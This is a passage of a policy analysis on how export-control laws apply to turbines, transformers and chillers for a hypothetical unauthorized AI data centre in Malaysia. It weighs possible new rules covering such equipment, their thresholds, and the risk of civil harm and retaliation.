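American law might also apply, because the transformer contains American parts. Under the de minimis rule, as described in BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a foreign product becomes subject to the EAR if its controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. That share is 25% for ordinary goods going to Malaysia or China, and 10% for a few countries, such as Iran.

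The word "controlled" does most of the work in the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Classify each American part.
2. Keep only the parts that would need a licence if someone shipped them separately to the same country.
3. Add up the value of those parts.
4. Divide the total by the price of the finished product.

Suppose the transformer costs $3 million and contains three kinds of American part, including bushings, which carry current through the tank wall, and a tap changer, which adjusts the voltage while the transformer is running.

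| American part | Value | Classification | Licence needed for Malaysia? | Value that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bushings | $150,000 | EAR99 | No | $0 |
| Tap changer | $240,000 | EAR99 | No | $0 |
| Electronic monitor | $60,000 | Low-level electronics entry | No | $0 |
| Total | $450,000 | | | $0 |

The three American parts make up 15% of the transformer's price, but the controlled share is 0% because none of them needs a licence for Malaysia. Even if all three counted, their combined value would be within the $750,000 limit, so the transformer would stay outside the EAR. A transformer with 60% American content would also stay outside if none of that content needed a licence for Malaysia.

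Whether a part counts as controlled content depends on where the product is going. The law firm ArentFox Schiff gives the example of a low-level American chip in a Chinese-made product. The chip counts if the product is going to Russia, because the chip itself would need a licence for Russia, but it wouldn't count if the product were going to Malaysia.

Suppose BIS adopted an end-use control on power equipment for unauthorized clusters. An American company would then need a licence to send bushings directly to this site, but the bushings inside the German transformer would not count as controlled content. The guidelines reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734*, a copy checked to August 2026, exclude part 744, which contains the end-use and end-user controls, from the calculation of controlled content. A new control in part 744 would therefore cover the American turbine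 but leave the German transformer outside American law, however many unlisted American parts it contained.

The exclusion makes sense for manufacturers. Without it, a transformer's legal status would depend on the customer, and the factory would have to repeat the calculation for every sale. But it means BIS cannot extend an end-use control to foreign equipment simply because American factories supplied some of the parts.

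Spare parts shipped separately from the transformer are treated differently. If a bushing fails in 2030 and the German company sends a replacement from its own warehouse, that replacement is subject to the EAR if it is American. BIS could therefore control some repairs to a transformer whose original delivery it had no power to stop. The German company could avoid this by stocking European spares that fit.

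### The chillers and the second transformer

The chillers carry an American brand but are made in Japan, which puts them under Japan's export controls rather than American ones. Japan's catch-all control concerns weapons, so the factory can ship them to a commercial cluster in Malaysia without a licence.

The EAR could apply to the chillers through their parts, but only American parts that need a licence for Malaysia count towards the limit. American compressors might well account for 30% of the price, which is over the limit, but ordinary refrigeration compressors don't need a licence, so they don't count. Even a complete American-made chiller can go to Malaysia without one.

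The chillers could also come under American jurisdiction through the technology used to make them. Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in plants that are themselves products of it. There are more than a dozen of these rules, according to Morgan Lewis, each limited to particular items, countries, parties or circumstances. They mostly concern subjects such as military goods, advanced computing and Russia. A Japanese-made chiller going to an unlisted buyer in Malaysia is unlikely to fall under any of them, even if its refrigeration circuit is based on an American drawing.

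The US government might still influence this order, even without legal authority over the goods. The brand's American parent presumably wants to stay on good terms with BIS, and it can tell its Japanese subsidiary to refuse the sale. A wholly Japanese competitor would have less reason to cooperate.

China's Export Control Law would let Beijing block the export of the Chinese transformer, but Beijing has good reason to permit it because the cluster will serve a Chinese company. American law does not apply to the transformer unless it contains an unusual amount of controlled American equipment.

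| Order | Law | What the seller would have to know before the law required it to act | Who would apply | Stopped today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American turbine | EAR | The turbine is for a weapons programme or another restricted use or user | American manufacturer, to BIS | No |
| German transformer | EU Dual-Use Regulation | The transformer is for a purpose in Article 4, which the seller must report | German manufacturer, to the German authority | No |
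| American-brand chillers from Japan | Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | The chillers are for weapons, or the user is involved in them | Japanese exporter, to the trade ministry | No |
| Chinese transformer | China's Export Control Law | The transformer may serve weapons or terrorism, or endanger China's security or interests | Chinese exporter, to the commerce ministry | No |

An official notice could also trigger a licence requirement under each of these laws, but only for the purposes that law covers. Without a notice, all four shipments are lawful, even though it is unlawful to ship the chips that the equipment will serve.

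### What changes if BIS lists the operator

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, among them Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced AI chips to unauthorized users or uses, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). Supplying the companies with any goods subject to the EAR now requires a licence, and BIS applies a presumption of denial. Megaspeed says it complies with American export law.

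The listing therefore covers power and cooling equipment too. In October, an American company could have shipped a turbine to a Speedmatrix data centre without a licence, provided no end-use control applied. Now it would need a licence and would probably be refused one.

If BIS listed the hypothetical cluster's operator in the same way, the American turbine would need a licence but the German transformer would not. The Entity List is in part 744, so BIS does not use it to identify controlled content, and the transformer's controlled share remains 0%. The same applies to the Japanese-made chillers. The listing would stop one of the four orders.

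BIS can extend a listing to more foreign goods by adding footnote 4, which applies one of the foreign direct product rules to the listed company. It did not do this for Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the omission left the company free to buy Nvidia chips, because a Taiwanese factory makes them. However, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. No such rule appears to cover transformers or chillers, so McGuire's criticism is more convincing for them than for chips.

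Footnote 4 might not help much with a transformer. It might cover an electronic monitor made with American chip technology, but the steel core and copper windings are much harder to describe as products of that technology. A German manufacturer could also replace the monitor.

Listing the tenant instead of the operator would have less effect, because a tenant that only rents the chips is not normally a party to the sale. But tenants can be more involved. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and received some of their assets as security, according to an unnamed person cited in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. BIS listed Apex too. Alibaba calls the decision erroneous and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

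Suppose the tenant paid its rent to the operator in advance and took the turbine as security. The operator would still be the purchaser, even if it bought the turbine with the tenant's money. But if the operator later defaulted and a listed tenant took over the turbine, the handover could be an in-country transfer that needed a licence.

The operator could also order through a new subsidiary while BIS's Affiliates Rule remains suspended. National Law Review notes that the rule will cover only foreign subsidiaries once it returns, so it would not automatically restrict an American one. But an American subsidiary would be little help, because it would still need a licence to send the turbine to its listed parent in Malaysia.

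### The same cluster in China

If the Chinese company builds its own cluster in China instead, the largest change affects the American turbine. The manufacturer could still ship it unless BIS sent a letter, but BIS would have a clearer basis for sending one than it has for the Malaysian site, because the cluster would very probably count as a supercomputer.

The German transformer's controlled content might rise slightly, because more American goods need a licence for China than for Malaysia. If the $60,000 monitor needed a licence, the controlled share would be 2%, far below the 25% limit. However, for China and the other Country Group D:5 countries, BIS's guidelines set the limit at zero for most parts from the military section of the American control list, so a single one would bring the whole transformer under the EAR. A manufacturer of civilian transformers would have no reason to use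 such a part.

Article 4 and Japan's control still would not apply, because the cluster would still be commercial.

Moving the site also makes the Chinese transformer a domestic purchase, so no export law applies and foreign governments might not see the order.

| Order | Malaysia, operator not listed | Malaysia, operator on the Entity List | China, no notice | China, BIS letter to the American manufacturer |
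|---|---|---|---|---|
| American turbine | Can ship | Licence, probably refused | Can ship | Licence needed |
| German transformer | Can ship | Can ship | Can ship | Can ship |
| American-brand chillers from Japan | Can ship | Can ship | Can ship | Can ship |
| Chinese transformer | Can ship | Can ship | Domestic sale | Domestic sale |

Germany or Japan could stop its own exports by official notice only with evidence that the cluster served a purpose in its law.

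### How much a refusal would delay the cluster

A refusal delays the site only if the replacement arrives after the site needs it. Suppose the operator orders a transformer at the start of the project and needs it in month 24. The table gives the delay for three refusal dates and two delivery times, if the operator has no spare and orders the replacement on the day of the refusal.

| Refusal | Replacement takes 12 months | Replacement takes 24 months |
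|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | No delay | 3 months |
| Month 12 | No delay | 12 months |
| Month 23 | 11 months | 23 months |

A licence requirement can arise at any time before shipment, and a late refusal is much more disruptive than an early one. If BIS listed the operator in month 23, the manufacturer would have a nearly finished turbine that it could not deliver. This would hurt the manufacturer too, though it could probably resell a standard turbine if other buyers were waiting. An operator that feared a listing would order early from a supplier outside American jurisdiction, and might also pay for a reserve order.

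The hypothetical operator already has a backup transformer. If Germany refused the licence for one in month 23, the Chinese transformer could carry the whole site alone, and the cluster would still open on time. Until the operator found another transformer, though, a fault could shut down every computer that depended on the grid. A cautious bank might object to that risk.

The chillers are the easiest equipment to replace. The operator needs 16, can buy them from more than one company, and can start the first data halls when a few have arrived. Each chiller serves about 4,400 chips. If the American brand withdrew, the engineers would have to adapt the pipework and controls to another model, which would take much less time than waiting for a new turbine.

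Losing the turbine would do the most damage. With 60 megawatts from the grid, the operator could run about 43,000 chips, and the other 27,000, which cost $675 million, would have no power. If chips last five years, the unpowered ones lose about $135 million of value for each year they stand idle. At an assumed turbine price of $40 million, the operator could pay another manufacturer twice as much for faster delivery and recover the extra $40 million if the turbine arrived four months sooner.

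The buyer might also find a German or Japanese turbine at the ordinary price, and the refusal would then mainly hurt the American factory. If every suitable manufacturer had a long waiting list, the refusal would delay the buyer, because even a willing supplier could not deliver quickly. The turbine market at the time of the refusal may therefore matter more than the wording of the control.

Moving the idle chips might be quicker than finding another turbine. The Business Times reports that Malaysia has secured electricity for 12,300 megawatts of planned data centres, and the chips need about 38 megawatts, or 0.3% of that. Much of this capacity does not exist yet, and some owners would refuse the tenant. But chips are easier to move than a transformer. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that, according to Malaysia's trade minister,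 some parties had rented space in the country's data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. A control on new power equipment would not affect a building that already had its own.

If the United States, Germany and Japan all refused their orders, the site could still open with the Chinese transformer, 60 megawatts from the grid and about ten chillers from another supplier, since factories in China and elsewhere make large ones. The refusals would probably limit the cluster to 60% of its planned size for a time. The three governments could stop it entirely only if China also refused to supply equipment for a Chinese company.

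Refusing to supply parts and repairs could have more effect after the site opens, because the operator can't change supplier without replacing the turbine. If BIS then listed the operator, the turbine might run for months or years before it needed an American part, but the operator would eventually risk losing 40 megawatts. A German manufacturer that refused to service a transformer would have much less influence, because a transformer needs far fewer parts.

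The Malaysian government could stop the cluster more directly, since the site can't open at 60 megawatts without the grid. It also plans to bill data centres for capacity they reserve but don't use, which would make every month of delay more expensive for this operator. Its planned disclosure rules would help only if someone checked the figures. According to Tom's Hardware, as cited by The Vanguard USA, it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from its power consumption alone.

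## What a rule for power and cooling equipment would have to specify

Even if BIS listed the operator of the Malaysian cluster, three of its four equipment orders could go ahead. A government that wanted to stop them would have to write a new rule. The government would need to decide which use to forbid, which goods to cover, how large a site must be and what the seller must know for the rule to apply, and which other governments should join. Earlier controls settled these points in very different ways.

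| Control | Forbidden use | Goods | Minimum size | Seller's knowledge | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Weapons of mass destruction; some military uses; parts for illegally exported military goods | Unlisted dual-use items | None | Awareness or official notice | 27 EU states |
| § 744.23, chip factories | Making advanced chips in D:5 countries or Macau | Any item subject to the EAR | None | Knowledge or notice | United States |
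| § 744.24 | Computing for companies from D:5 countries or Macau | Chips, servers, related software and technology | 12,000,000 TPP | Knowledge, with a duty to ask about customers | United States |
| Ethane letters | Military use in China | Ethane | None | Irrelevant once the letter arrives | United States |
| Russian controls | Any use in Russia | Goods on lists of customs codes | Rarely any | Irrelevant for direct shipments | United States, EU and other allies |
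| UN controls on Iraq | Military or weapons use | Nearly all goods; from 2002, a list | None | Irrelevant, because the UN reviewed each contract | All UN members |

The simplest new rule would combine the goods in § 744.23 with the purpose in § 744.24.

### The forbidden use

A government could require a licence for equipment "for a data centre that operates advanced chips exported, transferred or used without a required licence". This wording would cover equipment for the Malaysian site but not for a Chinese tenant whose chips had a licence. It would also not cover data centres whose chips never needed an American licence, such as chips made in China or bought by a Chinese company before the controls began. Whether a transformer sale needed a licence would depend on how disputes about chip law were resolved, including the one over BIS's claim that some rented clusters were unlawful before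 November 2026.

The rule could instead cover equipment "for any data centre above the minimum size that is not on the authority's register". The Ohio factory would then have to check a registration number, which it could do on the day of shipment without knowing anything about chips or tenants. Stockpiled and Chinese-made chips would no longer create a gap, because the register would cover the building regardless of which chips it held. But someone would have to run the register and decide whom to exclude, and a developer who lied about a site's tenants when registering it would still get the transformer.

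### The goods

If the rule covered "any item subject to the EAR", a buyer would have no uncontrolled American substitute, but even the supplier of a data centre's fire doors would have to ask about Chinese tenants. A list of customs codes would spare that supplier, and might cover liquid-filled transformers over 10 MVA, gas turbines over 5,000 kilowatts, the generating sets that contain them, and chillers. A developer could avoid the transformer control by replacing each 120 MVA unit with twelve units of exactly 10 MVA. The site would need more land and switchgear, but the added cost would be small compared with $1.75 billion of chips.

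A compromise could draw on the wording of BIS's discontinued authorisation for data centres. A rule on "power and cooling equipment necessary for a data centre" would cover the twelve small transformers and exclude the fire doors. Sellers would have to judge what counts as necessary, so customs officers would probably still want the codes.

### The minimum size

Copying the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP would keep the rule consistent with the control on chips, but a transformer manufacturer can read the megawatts from a building's electrical drawings and can't calculate TPP from them. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, so a threshold of 10 megawatts would allow about 7,700 of them, ten times as many as the TPP threshold. According to the same work, the computing chips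 can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so after three years the same limit would allow about four times as much computing.

A lower threshold also covers far more buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but can only place the number above one megawatt between 1,325 and 30,000.

They also find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly from their cooling plant. At one megawatt, a site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and at 0.1 megawatts the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Transformer orders would therefore add the most information to satellite imagery at smaller sites, where the equipment is hardest to distinguish from that of ordinary buildings. A rule with a 10-megawatt threshold would be easier to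 run, but governments can already find many of the sites it would cover.

Some proposed agreements set limits too low for any equipment rule to match. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s. With cooling, 16 of these chips draw about 22 kilowatts, which is below the minimum capacity for a chiller to be on the American control list.

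### Extending § 744.24

An American rule could combine several of these choices in one new paragraph of § 744.24:

> You need a licence to export, reexport or transfer any item subject to the EAR if you know that it is for the power or cooling system of a data centre with a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, and that the data centre provides, or will provide, the computing access described in paragraph (a)(1).

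The American turbine's manufacturer would need a licence if it had read the rental contract for the 100-megawatt site. So would the supplier of a 12-megawatt building where a Chinese company rented just over one megawatt of chips. The supplier of a 9-megawatt building that a Chinese company rented in full would not need one, even though the building's roughly 6,400 chips would provide more than eight times the TPP threshold. A threshold based on the tenant's share would avoid this result, but the equipment manufacturer doesn't know that share.

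The paragraph would not cover the German transformer, because its American parts do not bring it under the EAR. BIS could cover it by dropping the exemption for foreign products with little American content, as Morrison Foerster says the November rule does for chips. If BIS dropped the exemption for "any item", a German factory would have to seek its permission because a transformer contained American bushings. The factory would probably switch to European bushings, and the German government could reasonably complain that American law was governing a mostly German product.

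The rule would also have to deal with unfinished orders. In November BIS allowed 30 days for certain shipments already on their way, which is little help to a factory that has spent a year building a transformer to one customer's specification.

Anyone who wants the November rule to cover power equipment can propose that in comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. However, BIS would probably need a separate rule to cover it, because transformer makers had no reason to comment on this one.

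### What the seller must know

A rule that applied only "if you know" how the equipment will be used would cover a manufacturer that had seen the facility's rental contract, but it would miss most sales because transformers usually arrive before the facility has tenants.

Adding "or if you cannot determine who will use the data centre", modelled on the US control on Russian oil equipment, would catch many more unauthorized sites, but also honest developers who had no tenants yet. BIS has already moved partway in this direction for chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) agrees with Holland & Knight that suppliers are presumed to know of a forbidden use if a data centre withholds information about its customers.

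The person answering the factory's questions may not have the information either. According to the New York Times, Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that YTL said it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity, and that the November rule did not affect its colocation business, in which customers install their own computers. A company in that position buys the transformers, and if it does not think it needs to know who its tenants' customers are, the factory in Ohio will struggle to find out.

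Malaysia may soon collect some of this information. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will put the requirement into law, while *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) says the government is only considering this. The Digital Ministry expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027.

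The plan's timing is its most useful detail for a transformer maker, because companies planning new data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips when they apply. If they applied before ordering transformers, a factory could ask for proof of the disclosure, whereas disclosing chips only on import would be too late. Of Malaysia's 117 approved projects, 62 had not begun operating by November, so the plan could still affect many orders.

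The plan has since narrowed and will cover only chips subject to American export controls, The Straits Times reports, which would leave out a cluster of Chinese-made chips. The ministry also has no details yet of data centres' customers in China. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia now requires a permit for American AI chips to leave the country but no licence for them to enter, and that data centres do not have to name their end users.

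A foreign manufacturer might never see the disclosures. Royce Tan, the analyst who pointed out how little some operators know about their users, wants a confidential reporting system to protect commercial information. Malaysia could give the developer of each compliant site a certificate to show suppliers. The certificate would prove that the developer had made a disclosure, but somebody would still have to inspect the site to check whether the disclosure was true.

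### Which governments join

A rule limited to "items subject to the EAR" needs no other government's agreement, but it would catch only the American turbine.

An agreement among suppliers might read, "Each participant shall require a licence for the goods in the annex, and shall consult any participant that has refused the same buyer before granting one." If the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain signed it, it would cover three of the four orders, but not the Chinese transformer. The EU would need a new purpose in Article 4 or separate national measures to apply it. Only an agreement that included China would cover all four orders, and if China were willing to withhold transformers from its own companies' clusters, it would presumably be willing to restrict their chips as well.

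A site's host country can act without any control on equipment. After BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise data-centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. An operator that followed this advice could cut off a tenant's power immediately, whereas an export control might have no effect until the site next needed a spare part, which could take years.

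### One thousand transformer orders

Suppose factories in the participating countries receive 1,000 orders a year for large transformers going to Malaysia and similar countries, and 200 of them are for data centres. That share is plausible for Malaysia, whose government expects data centres to use 11% of the country's power in 2027 and 21% of a much larger total in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. Data centres would then account for about 29% of the growth in demand, but other transformers would replace old ones elsewhere.

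We also assume that 10 of the 200 data-centre orders are for unauthorized clusters, though the true number could be much higher or lower. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, but much of that may be lawful because the tenants have licences, run only recommender systems or use less advanced chips.

If the rule requires sellers to ask every buyer about the end use, they make 1,000 inquiries for 10 true cases, or 100 per case. If they ask only buyers they recognise as building data centres, and they recognise 90% of them, they make 180 inquiries and cover nine true cases, or 20 per case. The table shows how much the result depends on the number of unauthorized orders.

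| Unauthorized orders among the 1,000 | Inquiries per true case, asking everyone | Inquiries per true case, asking recognisable data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 4 |

Sellers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an inquiry. Suppose their inquiries lead them to suspect 80% of unauthorized buyers and 10% of innocent ones. If they question everyone, they will suspect eight unauthorized buyers and 99 innocent ones. Questioning only the recognisable data centres would reduce those numbers to about seven and 17.

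If each inquiry takes $5,000 of staff time, asking every buyer costs $625,000 for each unauthorized buyer that comes under suspicion, and asking only data centres costs $125,000. Both figures are tiny compared with the value of a large cluster's chips. The delays are more serious. If each suspected order waits three months for a licensing decision, innocent buyers wait a combined total of almost 25 years when sellers ask everyone, and just over four years when they ask only data centres.

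The narrower rule is better on these assumptions, but unauthorized buyers have a reason to hide that they are buying for data centres. If half of them ordered through a utility or described the site as a factory, sellers would make about 176 inquiries to reach five unauthorized buyers, or about 35 for each. The other five would receive their transformers without being questioned.

### What proposals for AI agreements contain

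Researchers who design international agreements on AI have considered facility equipment mostly as a source of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Their table of measures to prevent uncontrolled acquisition of computing power lists export controls on chip-making equipment (in two proposals) and AI chips (in three), but not on power or cooling equipment. Five of the eight proposals include monitoring power consumption, but only to find hidden sites.

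*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of equipment for building and operating data centres, so that inspectors can find advanced chips at undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes searching customs records for unusual movements of key components and equipment. Scher and colleagues would start with the sales records of chip makers and distributors, and they mention cooling equipment among the features that make a large data centre easy to recognise.

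*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes public statements and private documents from data-centre suppliers among 15 methods it calls supplementary, because each is very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. But evasion can create new evidence. In the paper's example, a government that hides a data centre underwater has to hire one of the few companies with experience of building such facilities, and the company's staff might then report it.

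These proposals suggest a milder alternative to licensing, in which manufacturers would report each delivery of a large transformer, turbine or chiller plant to a data centre, as American chip exporters already report certain shipments every month. No order would have to wait, so a false alarm would take up some of an official's time but would not delay an innocent buyer. Officials could compare the reports with chip licences and satellite images. They would have no power to stop a delivery, but they could use what they learned to send a letter or list the operator.

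### Controlling the chips or the building

The main argument against licensing the equipment is that governments can control chips more easily. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all the world's advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Transformers are made in many countries. An advanced chip also has a recognisable purpose and is already on the control list. Reviewing transformer orders would take up time that officials could spend on chip shipments.

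This argument is convincing for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, backed by the power to halt production, would be technically enough for now. If that system worked well, requiring a licence for transformers would add little.

Defenders of an equipment control can reply that chips already outside such a system still need power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each drew as much power as an H100, a million chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts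 including cooling, equal to the demand of fourteen 100-megawatt sites.

An equipment control would be most useful against a stockpile of unused chips. If a company had 70,000 smuggled chips in a warehouse and no building with enough power, refusing it a turbine could delay their use even after every chip control had failed. The control would be much less useful if the chips were already running or the company could rent data-centre space. Malaysia's 117 data-centre projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026), so there might soon be plenty of space to rent.

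The case for controlling equipment is weakest for chips a country makes itself. Advanced AI chips are far harder to make than transformers, so a country that can make them, such as China, will rarely depend on foreign transformers. Large gas turbines are a partial exception because fewer companies build them, but a site with a good grid connection doesn't need one. Equipment controls therefore make sense as a backup to chip controls, mainly against smuggled or stockpiled chips that don't yet have a data center to house them.

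### Civil harm and retaliation

The blackouts in Iraq are a reason to worry about restricting transformers. The usual response, that a private data centre's transformer serves only the data centre, does not cover every order. A national utility may buy the main transformers for a substation that also supplies homes. Exempting utilities would protect those homes but give unauthorized developers an easy way around the rule. A better exemption would apply only when most of the substation's capacity serves customers other than the data centre, which the manufacturer can usually check from the drawings.

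The economic harm to the host country would be larger and harder to avoid. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. Investors there have already become more selective since the American chip rules. An equipment control would give them another reason to hesitate, even if they had no Chinese tenants. Even if refusals affected only unauthorized sites, an innocent developer could still be harmed by waiting three months for a decision. Allowing a sale to go ahead after a deadline would limit the harm, but it would also let through some orders that officials had no time to investigate.

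Retaliation is a separate risk. China could use its own export law to withhold transformers or rare earths, and BIS's withdrawal of the ethane requirement suggests that such pressure works. Supporters of the control can rightly reply that Beijing already has that power and that Washington already takes this risk with its chip controls. But restricting ordinary electrical equipment would set a precedent that China could easily copy. If the United States can withhold a transformer because of who will rent the computers, China can do the same to a data centre in Texas, whose owner may find another transformer much harder to get than the Chinese company did.
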